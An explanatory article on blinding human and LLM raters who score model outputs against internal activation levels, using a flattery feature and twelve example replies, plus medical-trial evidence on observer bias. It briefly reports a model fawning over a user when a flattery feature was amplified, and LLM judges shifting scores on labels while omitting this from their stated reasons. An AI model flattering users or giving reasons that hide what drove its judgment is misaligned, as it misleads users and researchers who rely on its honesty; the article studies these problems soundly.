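# Blinded rating of language model outputs when raters know or can infer the internal activation levels

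## What is rated, what is hidden and from whom

In blinded rating, a person or language model scores text without knowing certain facts about where it came from. Researchers who study the inside of language models use it to test whether text with a higher activation level, a number measuring some internal signal in the model, also shows more of some behaviour, such as flattery. If the rater can see that number, they may partly base the flattery score on it, and agreement between the two is then weaker evidence that the signal is related to flattery.

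*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a standard checklist for reporting clinical trials, defines blinding as withholding information about the assigned treatments from people whom the knowledge might influence. It credits the first use of blinding in an experiment to Benjamin Franklin, who exposed mesmerism, a popular 18th-century healing technique, as a sham by blindfolding his subjects so that they could not tell when he was applying it. In a study of a language model, the internal activation level takes the place of the treatment.

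### Activations, features and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. It updates the list layer by layer and predicts the next token from the final version. These numbers are the model's activations. A single activation means little on its own because, as *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) explains, each concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list that grow stronger when the model represents a particular concept. They call a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one concept or pattern.

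One way to find a direction is by contrast. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, ran 100 pairs of inputs through a model, pairs like "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and averaged the differences between the two sets of activations. Another way is to use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions out of a large stock. In the notation of *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), the rebuilt list is

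$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_f z_f d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $b$ is a constant, and $z_f$, which is zero or positive, measures how strongly the text expresses that feature. For most features $z_f$ is zero at any given token.

People or other models name an autoencoder's features after it has learned them, usually by looking at text on which each feature is strong. The names can be wrong, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests. The label "the flattery feature" is therefore a hypothesis about what a direction represents, and rating text is one way to test it.

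Researchers can read an activation level by running text through the model and computing how far its activations point along the feature's direction. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, the level for a reply is the projection $s = \langle a, x \rangle$, where $x$ is the direction and $a$ is the model's activation at layer 20, averaged over all the tokens of the reply. The choice to average matters because a reply with one gushing sentence and five dry ones has a modest average but a high maximum.

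The other way is to set the level, which researchers call steering. While the model writes, the experimenter adds the direction to its activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

$v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, or dose. When $\alpha$ is zero the model runs as usual, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the concept. The units vary between studies. Zeng and colleagues first scale every direction to length one, whereas *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) states the strength relative to the average size of the activations at that layer. A strength of 2 in one paper therefore has no fixed relation to a strength of 2 in another, or to a reading of 2.

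Reading activation levels can show that a level and a behaviour go together, and steering can show that changing the level changes the behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues did both with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 64 activities, the level of a "blissful" direction correlated at 0.71 with how strongly the model preferred the activity. When they steered with the same direction at strength 0.5, the preference score of the steered activities rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. They calculated the preferences from the model's numbers for answer A and answer B, so there was no rater to blind. Few behaviours can be measured this way, and for flattery, somebody has to read the text.

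### Twelve replies and a rubric

A rater gives each item, or piece of text, a numerical score by applying a rubric, the written rules that define what each score means. Many studies use a language model as the rater, called an LLM judge. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, the judge is GPT-4.1-mini, which rates from 0 to 100 how strongly a reply expresses a trait. Researchers usually check an LLM judge against human judgments, though the check can be easy. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), one human judge agreed with the LLM judge on 27 of 30 sycophancy pairs and another on 28 of 30, but each pair contained one text that the LLM judge had scored below 20 and one it had scored above 70. This agreement doesn't show how well the LLM judge orders texts that are more similar in sycophancy.

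Flattery is a useful example because Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to compliments such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", the model normally corrected the mistake, but it fawned over the user when the feature was turned up.

In an example with invented numbers, a user shows a model an average poem and asks for its opinion. A researcher collects twelve replies, three at each of four known activation levels of a flattery feature (0, 2, 4 and 6). The researcher could get them by steering the model at four strengths, or by generating many replies without steering and picking three whose readings fall at each level. A rater then scores every reply from 0 to 10.

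| Activation level | Replies and their flattery scores | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R03: 1, R07: 2, R12: 4 | 2.3 |
| 2 | R01: 2, R06: 3, R10: 5 | 3.3 |
| 4 | R04: 3, R08: 6, R11: 5 | 4.7 |
| 6 | R02: 5, R05: 7, R09: 8 | 6.7 |

The correlation between level and score is 0.78, and one unit of activation goes with about 0.7 of a point of flattery.

The rubric has to define what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where the model echoes a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, where it flatters the user directly. A reply can do one without the other, for example by calling the poet a genius while correcting a wrong date. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) divides praise by whether it targets the person, the process or the outcome, and finds that most sycophantic praise targets the outcome. A rubric that counted "you are brilliant" but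 not "this poem is flawless" would miss most of this praise. For the twelve replies, 0 means no praise beyond what the poem deserves, and 10 means lavish praise of the poem or the poet regardless of quality.

Now the problem can be put exactly. Write $L$ for the activation level, $T$ for the text of a reply and $S$ for its score. The study asks whether $L$ goes with the flattery in $T$, but it has no direct measure of flattery, only $S$. If the rater receives the text and the rubric and nothing else, any link between $L$ and $S$ has to pass through the text. If the rater also receives $L$, the score can follow $L$ directly. R12 has a level of 0 and a score of 4, while R04 has a level of 4 and a score of 3, and a rater who knew the levels might well "correct" both. The resulting correlation would mix two links, and nothing in twelve pairs of numbers would separate them. So the rater has to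 score without the level. (Even then the text may give the level away, for instance if strong steering garbles the grammar.)

Blinding uses two files. The blinded file lists the replies under neutral identifiers, R01 to R12, and goes to the rater. The key file links each identifier to the reply's activation level and condition (the model, direction and steering strength that produced the reply). It is stored separately until the scores are final.

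### "Blinded" to what?

Studies of language models use "blinded" for quite different arrangements. Sometimes researchers hide which output was steered. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the judge receives a steered and an unsteered output in random order and has to pick the one that shows more of, say, happiness. The judge may still recognize the steered output because it reads oddly, so the researchers also chose at random whether to ask for happiness or sadness, which means a judge that always picked the steered output would often be wrong.

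In a reading study, raters should not know whether the text activated the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), annotators compared a new text with several texts known to activate a feature. They did not know whether the new text also activated the feature, was written for an unrelated feature, or was written for this feature but failed to activate it.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a different kind of blinded rating, in which raters judged whether features were interpretable without knowing which autoencoder or which place in the model each came from. They did know which examples activated a feature most, because their task was to explain those examples. Hiding where a feature came from is right for comparing autoencoders, but it would give no protection in a study of whether activation level tracks a behaviour.

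Other studies hide the model's identity. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants rated 620 answers from ten models with the models' names removed. But each participant had earlier collected answers by putting all 62 questions to all ten models, so anyone who remembered an answer could also remember which model gave it.

Others' scores can also be hidden from raters. The two annotators in *From Input to Output* (2026) saw neither the automated system's scores nor each other's labels. This makes their agreement (a rank correlation of 0.865 over 40 features) worth reporting, since annotators who can see each other's labels may agree for that reason alone.

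Last, researchers can hide the hypothesis. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, a 2016 checklist, treats the condition and the research hypotheses as separate things that a design may hide from participants. The distinction also applies to raters. A rater of the twelve replies may know that the researcher expects steering to increase flattery without knowing which replies were steered.

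*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of what was hidden and from whom, and its design is close to that of the twelve replies. Gao and colleagues steered two models at strengths of −2, 0 and +2 and had people score 180 of the responses from 0 to 10 for sycophancy, hallucination or refusal. Two annotators who were not involved in the experiments rated the responses, each in a different shuffled order. They could not see the model's identity, the steering strength, the automated score or any other information about the condition. An adjudicator, who could not see this information either, reviewed the 17 responses on which they differed by three points or more. The adjudicator was one of the paper's authors and so knew the research question. Because the paper reports who the raters were and what was hidden from them, readers can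 judge how much this matters.

### Blinded whom?

Medical trials show why a report should name the groups that were blinded. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a survey of 200 trials described as "double blind" found 18 different combinations of groups who were actually blinded. About one in five trials had not blinded the participants, the care providers or the data collectors. In *Who knew?*, Lang and Stroup (2020) count 11 groups that a trial might blind, so "double" could refer to any of 55 pairs. They propose replacing such adjectives with a table that lists, for each group, what information the trial withheld and how, and whether the blinding worked.

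The cast is smaller in a study of model text, and one member of it drops out. A patient who knows the treatment may feel better for knowing it, but a finished reply does not change with anyone's expectations. Animal research is in a similar position. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* notes that double blinding is beside the point for animals, which are not susceptible to the placebo effect, while blinding the person who assesses the outcome is almost always possible. For the twelve replies, the people who remain are these:

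| Role | Has to see | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | the replies, the rubric | activation level or steering strength, model identity, other scores, the hypothesis |
| Adjudicator, who settles large disagreements | the disputed replies, the rubric | the same, including who gave which score |
| Analyst, who compares scores with levels | scores and levels, joined by identifier | the true levels until the analysis plan is final |
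| Author of the rubric | a description of the behaviour | the twelve replies and their levels |

The lower two rows are easy to forget. An analyst who can see the levels may find a reason to drop R04, the reply that doesn't fit the trend. Whoever writes the rubric can introduce bias even earlier. If they notice that replies at high activation levels are full of exclamation marks and write a rule that exclamation marks count as flattery, the level affects every score even though no rater sees it.

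### Random assignment and concealed assignment

People often confuse two other safeguards, random assignment and random ordering, with blinding. Random assignment means using chance to determine which case receives which treatment. In a steering study, the cases are prompts and the treatments are steering strengths. If all the prompts that invite praise were run at high strength, flattery would rise with strength whatever the feature did, and blinding the raters would not prevent this. Researchers can often avoid the problem by running every prompt at every strength, as Gao and colleagues did. Shuffling the rows of a rater's file randomises their order, but it does not hide the steering strength if that is listed in the next column.

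Concealing the assignment sequence means that whoever enters the next case cannot know which treatment it will get. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, concealment protects the sequence until assignment and is always possible, whereas blinding protects it afterwards and is not always possible. A researcher who writes prompts by hand and knows that the next one will run at strength 6 could start to favour prompts that invite compliments. Blinding the rater cannot correct this, because the resulting text really does contain flattery.

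When researchers measure the activation level instead of setting it, each text already has its own level, along with its own topic, length and other features. There is no assignment to randomise or conceal, so blinding is the only one of these three safeguards left.

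## How knowing the activation level changes a score

Even an honest rater's scores can shift towards the activation levels if the rater knows them. Knowing the level can affect how the rater interprets a reply, which score they choose, whether they count a behaviour as present, and which scores they recheck.

### Four routes into a score

Suppose R08, one of the replies at level 4, tells the poet that "there is real feeling in these lines". That could be a fair remark about an average poem or mild flattery, and a rater who knows that the flattery feature was active is more likely to take it as flattery. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024) describes a similar experiment. Veterinary students trained to score social behaviour in pigs watched the same video twice, once mirrored and with slightly altered brightness. They believed that one version showed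 pigs bred to be sociable, and they recorded more friendly interactions and fewer hostile ones in that version. Nobody rewarded them for finding a difference, and the pigs on the video could not react to the label.

LLM judges respond to labels too. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to score identical documents for writing quality, and the scores changed with the filename. It is harder to tell whether a label changes how a judge interprets the text, because the judge's explanation is unreliable. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM judges pairs of texts with invented labels, such as the year of writing. Swapping the years changed many verdicts, yet on factual questions four of the six judges never mentioned the year in their reasons, so a researcher who checks for bias by reading the rationales will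 miss most of it.

The second route is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have seen, even when it is irrelevant. In the classic demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. Those who saw 10 said 25% and those who saw 65 said 45%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in eight LLM judges by attaching a random low "prior score" to fixed texts, and seven of the eight then scored the texts lower. The judges were also told that the text was a revision and which attempt it was, so the prior score may not explain the whole drop. How strongly an activation level anchors a rater probably depends on its units. If raters score from 0 to 10, a level of 6 looks like a suggested score. They wouldn't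 read a level of 240 that way, though they would soon learn that 240 is high.

Third, the rater can move the threshold for calling a behaviour present. At level 6, "nice work" may be enough to count as flattery, while at level 0 the rater wants something stronger. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describe the same problem with cuts, the thresholds physicists use to decide which events to keep. Often a wide range of cuts is equally defensible, and a physicist who can see how each one changes the result may choose one that favours the result they want. In their example of an analysis that starts with 2,500 events and applies ten cuts, letting through 1% too many at each cut produces an apparent signal of about three standard deviations. A rater who scores 180 replies makes at least 180 such choices. LLM judges are open to this as well. When Kapetanovic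 and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a wrong category for messages that it otherwise classified correctly, it switched to the wrong category in about 10% of cases.

The last route is rechecking only the surprising scores. *Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) calls this asymmetric attention and cites a study of three molecular-biology laboratories in which scientists blamed the experiment for 88% of the results that contradicted their expectations, and gave expected results little or no scrutiny. Suppose the rater of the twelve replies rereads the two surprising ones, lowering R12 from 4 to 3 and raising R04 from 3 to 4. Both new scores may be reasonable, but the correlation between level and score rises from 0.78 to 0.86. Rereading R03 or R09 might have changed their scores too, but the rater didn't recheck them because they fit the trend.

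An LLM judge that scores each reply in a separate call cannot revisit scores that look surprising, but the researcher running it can. The researcher can rerun the judge on those replies or reword its prompt until the scores look right. Knowing the activation levels can therefore change the scores even when the judge never sees them, unless the researcher is also blind to them.

### Vague rubrics leave more room

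All four routes require replies for which more than one score is defensible, and the wider that range, the more they can distort the scores. A scrupulous rater who stays within one point of the score they would have given blind could still go a point low at level 0 and a point high at level 6, with smaller shifts in between. This would add two points over six units of activation, or 0.33 points per unit, which is nearly half of the slope of 0.72 in the twelve replies.

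Knowing the activation level can shift a rater's score by less than a point for most replies if the rubric says to count the sentences praising the poet, but it might shift the score by three points if the rubric only asks, "How sycophantic is this, from 0 to 10?" Popov's instruction was similarly open-ended. It asked for a rating of "quality of writing" without explaining what any score meant.

The size of the effect also depends on the type of text, and a factual subject doesn't guarantee a small one. Kapetanovic and colleagues found the weakest effect in code review, where scores fell by an average of 0.05 on a five-point scale. Scores fell by about 0.3 in creative writing, summaries and factual answers, with the largest drop in factual answers. In Marioriyad and colleagues' figures for the year labels, at least five of the six judges shifted more on factual questions than on stories,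 although the paper concludes that creative writing amplifies the influence of labels. Perhaps the factual answers in a pair were closer in quality, so a label could more easily change the verdict.

### A model of the bias

*How might we interpret quantitative findings in simulation research more meaningfully?*, which deals with exercises using simulated patients, warns that when assessors know the participants, scores "may blend performance with expectation". A simple equation describes the blend:

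$$S = B + bL + E$$

As before, $S$ is the score and $L$ is the activation level. $B$ is the true behaviour, here the amount of flattery in the text as the rubric defines it, and $E$ is random variation in a rater's scores. The coefficient $b$ is the number of points the rater adds per unit of activation because they know the level, and it combines the effects of all four routes. It is zero for a rater who neither knows nor guesses the level.

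Now suppose that the feature has nothing to do with flattery, so that $B$ and $L$ are unrelated. Measure both in units that give them a variance of 1, let the noise have a variance of 0.5, and let $b$ be 0.4. The variance of the score is then

$$1 + 0.4^2 + 0.5 = 1.66$$

and its correlation with the activation level is

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1.66}} \approx 0.31.$$

The true correlation is zero, but with 180 replies, the number that people rated for Gao and colleagues, a correlation of 0.31 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.44. Most readers would take that as a clear finding. Collecting more replies would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

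### Why more raters don't help

The usual remedy for unreliable scores is to average several raters. If $k$ raters share the same $b$ and their noise is independent, averaging divides the noise variance by $k$ and leaves the bias alone:

$$\text{correlation with level} = \frac{b}{\sqrt{1 + b^2 + 0.5/k}}$$

| Raters averaged | False correlation with activation level | Agreement between two such panels |
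|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Very many | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The false correlation grows because the noise was partly hiding it.

Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the bias either. Two blind raters would correlate at 1/1.5, or 0.67, because their scores share only the true flattery. Two raters who know the levels would also share the bias, and would correlate at 1.16/1.66, or 0.70. A researcher who compared the two pairs would therefore think the unblinded raters slightly better. Born illustrates the general point with darts, which a consistent thrower can land in a tight cluster far from the bullseye.

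The calculation assumes that all the raters share one $b$. If their biases differ, averaging the scores leaves the mean bias, which could be small. Popov recommends averaging over several LLMs for this reason. In his results, when a filename credited a document to a rival company's model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised its score by 0.28 on average, Gemini 4 Argon lowered it by 0.18 and GPT-6.1 Sol lowered it by 0.02. The mean of the three is 0.03. The biases mostly cancel because the judges react to a rival's name in opposite ways. A label like "flattery feature: 6" has a much more obvious implication, so different judges probably won't react to it in opposite ways.

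LLM judges also tend to make the same mistakes in general. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The errors of any two judges correlated at 0.39 on average. The effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

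where $\bar\phi$ is that average correlation, and for nine judges it comes to 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise finds that mixing model families does not make errors independent when the judges share a prompt. Neither paper is about activation levels, so they don't show that judges share a $b$. They do make it unwise to assume that a varied panel will cancel one.

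*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) recommends comparing how well judges agree with one another and how well they agree with the truth. This is good advice for a task such as predicting the outcome of a test, where the outcome eventually becomes known. For flattery, there is no separate record of $B$ to compare the judges' scores with.

### When there is a real effect

So far the feature has had no connection with flattery. Usually the researcher has some reason to think that it does, and then the bias comes on top of a real effect. Let the true behaviour rise by $\beta$ points per unit of activation, with $U$ standing for whatever flattery has other causes:

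$$B = \beta L + U$$

Putting this into the first equation gives

$$S = (\beta + b)L + U + E.$$

The scores depend on $\beta$ and $b$ only through their sum. In the twelve replies the slope is 0.72, which could be a real effect of 0.72 with no bias, a real effect of 0.32 with a bias of 0.40, or no real effect and a bias of 0.72. All three predict the same scores, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Comparing raters shows only how much their biases differ. If one rater's slope is 0.6 and another's is 0.8, their biases differ by 0.2, but either rater could be unbiased, or both could be biased.

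Blind scores separate the real effect from the bias because they remove $b$. If raters who don't know the levels score the same replies and the slope is 0.40, then 0.40 estimates the real effect and the remaining 0.32 estimates the bias.

The other way is to show raters false levels. Call the displayed level $D$ and assign it at random, so that it has no connection with the true level:

$$S = \beta L + bD + U + E$$

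With honest labels, $D$ and $L$ are always equal, so a regression can't separate their slopes. Assigning the labels at random makes it possible to estimate each slope. In the simplest version, one group of raters sees the text R04 with a displayed level of 0, and another group sees the same text with a displayed level of 6. If their mean scores are 3 and 5, the six-unit difference in the label raised the score by two points, and $b$ is about 0.33.

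In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this design with ten LLM judges. The judges rated sets of story elements chosen either by themselves or by another model, and each set appeared under both a true and a false label. Labelling a set as the judge's own work raised its score by 0.43 on a seven-point scale. The true source made a difference of 0.02, as expected, because the researchers had matched the sets on blind scores beforehand. Using those blind scores as a baseline, they also found that six of the ten judges both raised scores for "own" work and lowered them for the work of "another language model", which labelled scores alone could not have shown.

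A researcher can estimate how much a label biases raters by giving the same text to another person, or to a fresh copy of the same LLM judge, with a different label or none. Klein and Roodman write that the size of an experimenter's bias cannot be estimated and that prevention is therefore the only option. That seems right for a physicist who makes a long series of decisions about one data set and can't go back to not knowing the answer, but it is too pessimistic about raters. However, people may not believe false labels. In *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters*, nine of 38 medical teachers who had received information about a trainee's past performance did not find it credible, mostly because it didn't fit what they saw. Raters could likewise disbelieve a label of 6 on a curt reply, which would make the estimate of $b$ too low.

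The equation also simplifies by treating the bias as a straight line with the same slope for every text. In a test on one summary, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 points for each point of the prior score it was shown. On one creative-writing text the size of the number made almost no difference, though the presence of the added information lowered the score. A warning to disregard the information brought the slope for the summary close to zero, but the scores stayed almost half a point lower than without it. Such a constant drop is harmless if every reply comes with a number, since it moves all the scores equally. If only the steered replies come with one, it creates a false difference between steered and unsteered text. (Telling the judge to reason step by step made things worse and raised the slope to 0.51.)

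### When the bias runs the other way

$b$ can also be negative. A rater who worries about being swayed by the level may overcompensate and score high-level replies too low. Another rater may see a level of 6, expect gushing praise, and find an ordinary compliment tame by comparison.

If the feature is unrelated to flattery and $b$ is −0.4, the false correlation becomes −0.31. Agreement between two raters is again 0.70 because it depends on $b^2$, so it can't be used to tell the direction of the bias. A bias of −0.4 is more worrying when the real effect is 0.4, because the slope is then zero and the researcher concludes that a working feature does nothing. Unblinded scores therefore shouldn't be treated as an upper limit on the real effect, and a null result shouldn't be trusted on the grounds that the raters had every reason to find something.

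A possible example comes from fisheries research. In *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings* (Uhlmann, Yochum and Ampe, 2020), people scored the reflexes of sole in short video clips that stated how long each fish had been out of the water. Some clips appeared twice, once with the true time and once with 15 or 30 minutes added. Among novices who expected long exposure to weaken the fish, the average score for the body flex reflex rose from 51 to 59 when the stated time was longer. Raters also agreed least on this reflex, with almost no consistency between them. Overcorrection would explain the result, but the study didn't test for it, and the other three reflexes showed no such shift.

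### Clear rubrics and trained experts

The fish study is good evidence for the view that a precise rubric or an experienced rater makes blinding unnecessary. Overall, it found no bias towards what raters expected, and Uhlmann and colleagues suggest that this was because the criteria were unambiguous. For instance, raters judged whether the tail moved beyond the plane of the hand. The study of medical teachers also found no shift in ratings, although in earlier studies ratings had moved towards the information supplied.

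Flattery is harder to define than tail movement, however, and detailed rubrics have failed elsewhere. Chae and colleagues described the lowest and highest scores on each of four dimensions to their judges, and the labels still shifted scores on all four. The students in the pig experiment had been trained in the exact behaviours they scored, and Kapetanovic and colleagues note that anchoring in people persists despite expertise and incentives to be accurate. Among LLM judges, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* finds that the order of two answers affects stronger models less, but still affects them. Anchoring did not steadily decrease with size across three Llama models. The smallest showed a large effect, the middle one no detectable effect, and the largest a small one.

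More fundamentally, the objection depends on $b$ being zero for a particular rubric and rater. That may be true, but ordinary unblinded scores cannot show it. Testing it requires blind scores or false labels, and once blind scores exist there is little reason to prefer unblinded ones. Uhlmann and colleagues, whose results are among the most reassuring, still recommend that raters not know how an animal has been treated.

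## What happened when raters were told what they should not know

Medical researchers have measured the effect of unblinded assessment more often than anyone else. Their estimates range from no effect to a large exaggeration of how well treatments work, and much of this variation seems to come from differences in how they made the comparison. There are fewer experiments on animal behaviour and on LLM judges, but some are closer to the case of the twelve replies.

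### Odds ratios, and the ratio between two of them

Suppose that 100 patients receive a new wound dressing and another 100 receive the old one. An assessor who doesn't know who got which finds 40 unhealed wounds in the first group and 50 in the second. The odds of failure are 40 to 60 with the new dressing and 50 to 50 with the old one, and dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

$$\frac{40/60}{50/50} = 0.67$$

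A value below 1 favours the new dressing. A second assessor, who knows which dressing each patient received, examines the same wounds and counts 30 failures and 50. This assessor's odds ratio is

$$\frac{30/70}{50/50} = 0.43$$

The ratio of odds ratios is the unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one, here 0.43/0.67, or 0.64. A ratio of 1 means that knowing the treatment made no difference to the result, and a ratio below 1 means that it made the treatment look better. In this example the two assessors disagree about 10 patients out of 200, but papers usually describe 0.64 as a 36% exaggeration, which sounds as if the assessor misjudged a third of the patients.

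Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, reviewed 24 studies of how a trial's methods relate to its results. Four of these studies compared trials with and without blinded assessors, mixing objective and subjective outcomes. The pooled ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13), so there was no sign of an average effect. For subjective outcomes alone, however, unblinded assessment gave ratios of 0.64 for yes-or-no outcomes and 0.73 for the time until an event, and an extra 0.23 standard deviations of benefit for outcomes on a scale.

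Blinding probably matters for subjective outcomes and not for objective ones, since an assessor's hopes can't change whether a patient has died. But these figures don't establish that. The 1.01 comes from comparing different trials, while each of the subjective figures comes from a single study that compared two assessments within the same trials. Either the type of outcome or the study design could therefore account for the gap.

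### Two assessors for the same patients

The pooled ratio of 0.64 comes from *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012), which covers 21 randomised trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, both a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as how severe a patient's angina was or whether a fracture had healed. The unblinded assessors gave the more optimistic result in 15 of the 21 trials. The confidence interval for the pooled ratio is 0.43 to 0.96, and the ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so the average is a poor guide to any one trial.

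Unblinded assessors were more lenient towards both groups, recording 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors among control patients and 35% fewer among treated patients. Equal leniency towards both groups would do little to distort the comparison, so most of the bias comes from the extra leniency towards treated patients.

A few changed verdicts were enough to produce the bias. In the 12 trials with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Across the trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have brought the ratio back to 1. In a study with 180 replies, 3% is five or six replies. So even if unblinded scores mostly match blind ones, that is weak evidence that they are unbiased.

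Flattery is scored on a scale, so the companion study is the closer parallel. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients, in which assessors rated outcomes such as wrinkles, panic symptoms and the severity of Parkinson's disease. Unblinded assessors found treatment effects 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.40. Because the blinded effects were small, this amounts to an exaggeration of 68%, with a wide interval from 14% to 230%. The difference also varied between trials, from unblinded assessors adding 1.10 standard deviations to the effect to subtracting 0.14.

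The bias may also go against the experimental treatment. Page and colleagues list one group of trials separately because the new treatment was the same drug in another form. Patients with a viral eye infection took it as tablets instead of receiving it through a vein. The ratio for these trials was 1.33, so the unblinded assessors made the tablets look worse, though the interval (0.98 to 1.82) narrowly includes no effect. The assessors may have expected the intravenous drug to work better. A rater who doubts that steering works could similarly bias the scores downwards.

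### The studies that found nothing

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) ran a larger and more careful comparison between trials, known as MetaBLIND, and reported it in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They took 142 meta-analyses, each pooling trials of the same question, and compared the blinded and unblinded trials within each one. They analysed blinding of patients, care providers and assessors separately, and wrote to some of the trials' researchers to ask who had been blind to what. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), based on 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials.

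The bias also did not grow as outcomes became more subjective. The ratio was 0.94 for outcomes that needed little judgement, such as heart rate, and 1.10 for outcomes that needed a lot, such as a depression score. If anything, this is the opposite of the expected pattern, although 1 is well inside both intervals. Moustgaard and colleagues write that the result surprised them.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), a later systematic review of 47 studies, again found an effect. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio was 0.86 when two assessors judged the same patients and 0.82 when the comparison was between trials. The reviewers rated the first figure as moderate-certainty evidence and the second as low-certainty. They also reported a ratio of 1.04 after adjusting for other flaws, but that figure comes from a single study with the same 46 meta-analyses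 and 397 trials as MetaBLIND, so it isn't separate support for a null result.

| Source | What it compares | Amount of evidence | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012 | Two assessors, same patients | 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Two assessors, same patients | 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 1,579 trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
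| Page and colleagues | Different trials, all outcomes | 4 studies | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials, subjective outcomes | 397 trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

Comparing two assessments within one trial is the stronger design, and the notation for the twelve replies shows why. Let $\beta_1$ be the real effect in a blinded trial, $\beta_2$ the real effect in an unblinded trial, and $b$ the bias that comes from knowing the treatment. The difference between the two trials' results is

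$$(\beta_2 + b) - \beta_1 = b + (\beta_2 - \beta_1).$$

When both assessors see the same patients, the real effect is the same for both and the last term vanishes. When the trials differ, it vanishes only if blinded and unblinded trials have, on average, equally effective treatments and equally good methods. But their methods are not equally good. Moustgaard and colleagues found that trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of concealing the assignment sequence properly and twice the odds of having complete outcome data.

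Those differences ought to make a lack of blinding look worse than it is, so a null result is harder to dismiss. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest one that works in the other direction. Trials that imitate everyday practice take a wide range of patients and don't enforce the treatment strictly, so they tend to find smaller effects, and they may also be less likely to use blinding. If so, their smaller real effects could cancel the bias. The difference between blinded and unblinded results would also shrink if some "blinded" assessors worked out the treatment during the trial, or if reviewers were more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials that agreed.

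Still, comparisons between trials can detect the effects of not blinding people other than assessors. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, 2018) compared 540 dental trials. Effects were 0.12 standard deviations larger where patients were not blinded and 0.19 larger where neither patients nor assessors were, but only 0.06 larger (−0.06 to 0.18) for unblinded assessors alone. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for side effects. For assessors, the ratio was 1.00 across 858 trials and 1.01 for subjective outcomes. When the analysis excluded studies in which no harm occurred, however, the ratio was 0.64 for unblinded participants and 0.68 for unblinded care providers. The null results for assessors deserve some weight because the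 same method detected these other effects.

The within-trial studies also have weaknesses. Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked their 21 trials for five differences between the two assessments other than blinding, and every trial had at least one. In some, the unblinded doctor examined a wound in person while the blinded one looked at a photograph. Trials with two sets of assessors are also rare, and it isn't clear how far their results apply to other trials.

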